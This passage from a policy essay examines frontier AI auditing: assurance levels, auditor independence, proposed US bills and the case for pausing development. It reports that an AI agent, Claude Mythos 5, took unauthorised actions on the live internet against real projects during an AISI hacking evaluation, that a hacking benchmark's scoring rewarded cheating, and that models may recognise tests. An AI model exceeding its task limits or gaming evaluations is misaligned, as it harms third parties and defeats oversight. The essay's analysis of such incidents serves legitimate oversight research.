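Embedded assessors choose a few questions and study them closely. An audit would cover a company's safety and security as a whole, including its decision-making, and compare them with the company's claims and an outside standard. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, January 2026) sets out the most detailed proposal. It calls for auditors to examine misuse, unintended behaviour by models, the theft of models or data, and social harms such as addiction to AI.

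An audit can range from a quick look at documents to a months-long investigation, so Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show how much confidence an audit deserves.

| Level | What the auditor relies on | What the audit can establish | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Largely on information from the company | Mainly the properties of a particular system | The best of current practice, proposed as a baseline |
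| AAL-2 | More non-public information and fewer of the company's own statements | Risks across the company | A near-term goal for the leading developers |
| AAL-3 | Fewer assumptions still | The full range of systems, processes and risks | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Enough direct evidence to avoid trusting the company | That the company has not deceived the auditor in any significant way | Not yet feasible |

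To reach a higher level, an auditor would need more access to the model's internals, the training process, data on how computing power is divided, and the company's governance records and staff. Some of this work could take place on company premises, with only part of the audit team allowed to see the most sensitive files. Brundage and colleagues also want each conclusion to list the conditions it depends on and to lapse automatically when one no longer holds. If an audit cleared a model with a certain filter, that conclusion would lapse when the company changed the filter.

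Even at AAL-2, an auditor could not rule out that a company had hidden an important result. METR's work at Anthropic probably comes closest to that level, because METR's staff could read private reports and interview employees, but the work covered only one subject, not the whole company.

If the company pays the auditor, the auditor has a reason to please it. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose their financial ties, and standard contracts that stop companies from shopping around for a lenient auditor. They also want people who move between AI companies and auditors to wait before starting the new job. They call for urgent work on other ways to pay for audits, and for a nonprofit that audits the auditors, modelled on the US board that oversees accounting firms. This last idea seems to deserve priority, because accreditation is of little use if nobody checks the applicants, as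 happened when the US government registered the fake medical review board.

Anthropic will pay Accenture to evaluate it, although Anthropic says pooled or government funding would be better (Stanciuc, *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, 2026). Both companies expect to invest at least $1 billion in this work over five years (Anthropic, *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation*, 2026). Accenture is large enough to survive losing Anthropic as a customer, so it may be able to report unwelcome findings. But it also makes money by helping other businesses use AI, and a report that frightened them would hurt that work.

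The proposal wouldn't force a company to act on an unfavorable audit. Brundage and colleagues suggest making audits a condition of government contracts, which would give companies some reason to act on the results without creating a new power to block models. Some of the proposal's many contributors work at METR, Apollo and Transluce, which could gain from it, though this doesn't make its diagnosis wrong.

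*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the White House's SI Force has told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by 31 December. Companies that hurry to meet that deadline may get audits closer to AAL-1 than AAL-2.

### A complement or a check?

The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own industry body, sees a more modest role for outsiders. Its *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) describes outside tests as a complement to internal assessment rather than a replacement, because internal teams know their systems best. Outsiders can confirm the company's work, test the model with their own methods, or supply expertise and staff that the company lacks.

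Each of these would have caught different mistakes at OpenAI. An outsider who reran OpenAI's version of ExploitGym, the hacking evaluation, might have noticed that the scoring rewarded cheating. One who only reviewed the design on paper would probably have missed this, because the flaw was in OpenAI's implementation of a sound design. The Forum acknowledges that a review of methods can't catch errors that appear only when someone runs the test.

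The Forum lets the developer decide when to bring in outsiders and how deeply they look. It suggests that limited confirmation may be enough for a model far from a dangerous threshold, with broader testing for one that is close. That saves scarce experts for the models that need them most. But the company's own reviewers judge how close the model is. If they underestimate this, they will also order the limited check, which is least likely to reveal their mistake. Requiring outsiders to test a random sample of the models cleared as low-risk would reduce this danger and would take few extra resources.

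### What governments can see and stop

State institutes can help where the necessary knowledge is secret. A government tester can have a security clearance, consult weapons scientists and learn what hostile states can already do. The Forum itself thinks outside tests may be particularly useful in classified areas, where a developer may lack both data and expertise. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), whose staff don't lose money if a release is delayed, has also shown through its work on Astra that a state body can build harder hacking tests than most companies would.

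A state institute can still have a political interest in the result, because its government may want the country's AI companies to succeed. If its reasoning is classified, outsiders can't check it any better than they can check a company's. AISI can report that a model is dangerous but can't stop its release.

The three proposals in Congress would go further. All would create a regulator in the US Commerce Department, set up government evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws. The table shows how they differed on 4 December 2026, according to Hashim and colleagues.

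| Proposal | Approach to testing | How the government could stop a model | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Rep. Lori Trahan) | Government evaluations, but no binding federal safety standards | By blocking it | Revised bill |
| MONITOR Act (Sen. Adam Schiff) | Government evaluations as part of a licensing system | By refusing the approval it needs before release | Newly introduced bill |
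| SAFE AI Act (Reps. Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy) | Government evaluators inside the companies | By blocking it, or by limiting how fast capabilities may grow | Discussion draft |

When a regulator is short of experts, requiring a licence for every model can produce very different results from giving the regulator the power to block models. Suppose developers finish ten models in a year and the agency can examine only four of them properly. The other six would go ahead if the agency had to act to block them, but under licensing they would have to wait or be approved on thin evidence. Licensing is safer only if officials are willing to keep companies waiting. The 737 MAX needed approval from the Federal Aviation Administration, which gave it while knowing too little about the plane's new flight software.

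The SAFE AI Act comes closest to covering all four of a reviewer's needs, since its evaluators would have access, a public employer and a regulator with the power to act. It would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, which would give their own reviewers another reason to be careful. But most of its measures would take 18 months to start. A developer with a major release roughly every 110 days could put out about five in that time.

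None of this is close to becoming law. The current Congress ends in early January, and sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill it hasn't passed. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that eleven other AI bills, including one that would require outside audits, had cleared committee but not reached the House floor by mid-September.

### Why outsiders also need checking

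In 2025, the Frontier Model Forum described outside assessment as a young field, with few organisations able to run rigorous and secure assessments. *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) still found many questions about the science and the evaluators' independence. METR has worked on risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. This gives it a rare view of the whole industry, but a blind spot in its methods could affect the review of almost every leading developer at once.

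Evaluators also come from the same small social and professional circle as the people they evaluate. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, concludes that METR is not. Gyges quotes METR's admission that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. An accountant with ties that close might have to withdraw from an audit. Gyges also considers METR's team too small, and objects that Anthropic can take back any authority it gives METR.

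The first two complaints are serious, but Gyges made them seven weeks before METR published its findings on Anthropic. An evaluator that wanted to protect its friends at Anthropic would be unlikely to announce that the company had plausibly crossed its own danger threshold. The third complaint still stands. METR kept its access after one awkward report, but nobody knows whether it would do so after a finding that threatened a launch worth billions of dollars.

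Outside assessors can also cause harm. On 28 July 2026, AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving its research systems during a hacking evaluation. AISI's *Incident Report* found that in 10 of 122 runs an AI agent had taken unauthorised action on the live internet against real people and organisations. In the worst case, Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 acted against a real software project. AISI contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it and later reported that it had caused no real-world harm.

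AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access, which was standard in its hacking tests at the time, and had switched off some safety filters. It discovered the problem eight days after OpenAI had traced the Hugging Face attack to one of its own evaluations. OpenAI had at least meant to keep its agents off the internet, whereas AISI relied on the models to stay within the limits of their task, even though it was in doubt whether models would respect such limits.

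It could probably have found the problem sooner by reading some early results. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 went beyond its task in 9 of its 43 runs. At that rate, checking the first ten runs before starting the rest would have had about a 90% chance of revealing at least one case (1 − (34/43)¹⁰). The two reports together imply that the other models did this in only one of the remaining 79 runs, so testers used to those models might have seen no reason to check.

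AISI responded well. It published its report within a week, has since improved the security and monitoring of its evaluations, and no longer gives agents internet access by default. A company under commercial pressure might have been slower. But the test shows that public employees with expertise and no shares at stake can make the same kind of mistake as a developer's staff.

METR recognised early that it would need supervision too. When it was still called ARC Evals, it appointed a committee to oversee its most dangerous work, because unsupervised experiments could do harm and its methods could help others develop dangerous capabilities. ARC Evals' *Catastrophic Risk Oversight Committee* explains that the committee could only advise, much like OpenAI's SAG, but that its members could also criticise the organisation in public. The SAG's published rules contain no similar right, though granting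 one would be a small burden. METR's concern was warranted, since it has disclosed two security incidents of its own in 2026.

### Should companies build models that nobody can assess?

If neither a company's reviewers nor outside assessors can tell whether the strongest models are safe, perhaps nobody should build them until someone can. Senator Bernie Sanders wants to ban superintelligence, according to *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (Stanciuc, 2026). After reading METR's findings about Anthropic, Mowshowitz (2026) warned in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that AI systems might be less than a year from fully taking over their own improvement, and that this would probably go very badly. He said the public could stop the companies, or the companies could choose to stop. Some employees of Anthropic and OpenAI also want a halt, because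 they think their companies' strongest internal models can't be released safely.

This argument puts the burden of proof on the developer, as medicine does with a new drug, so it doesn't require proof that a model is dangerous. It would be hard to answer if assessors could establish nothing, but they can establish quite a lot about some dangers. AISI showed that Astra could break into a hardened network, and METR found gaps in Anthropic's monitoring. The uncertainty is much greater for biological weapons, models that can recognise a test, and the automation of AI research. A limit that covered only those subjects would fit the evidence better than a ban on every stronger model, but a general-purpose model can't easily improve in some subjects without improving in others.

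Enforcing a limit also requires measurement, which brings back some of the difficulty the limit was meant to avoid. Suppose the SAFE AI Act passed and the government forbade a company's models to improve at more than 1.5 times their past rate. METR's main estimate for Anthropic was 1.9 times, but reasonable changes to the analysis gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. Whether the company had broken the law could therefore depend on the method used.

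Computing power is much easier to measure. California already uses it to decide which models its law covers, and a regulator could cap it without expertise in virology. But developers keep finding ways to get more from the same amount of computing power. If AI accounts for most of the speedup in Anthropic's research, as METR suspects, a fixed cap would restrain capabilities less each year.

Another common objection is that a company or country that stops alone may hand the lead to a less careful one. This is a good reason to want a limit that covers all the leading developers, but a weaker reason to do nothing, because every company can use it as an excuse. Even if embedded assessors can't certify that a model is safe, they could confirm that a training run had stopped, which is far simpler. Amodei has called their access the key step in verifying any promise to slow down.

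Delay would also make people wait longer for whatever a better model could do for medicine or science, and the risks from existing models would remain. The extra time would be useful only if someone used it to develop better tests, such as a way to measure biological uplift. A slower pace would at least let assessors finish evaluating one model before the next is ready. Whoever decided when to lift the limit would still need much of the evidence that is missing today.
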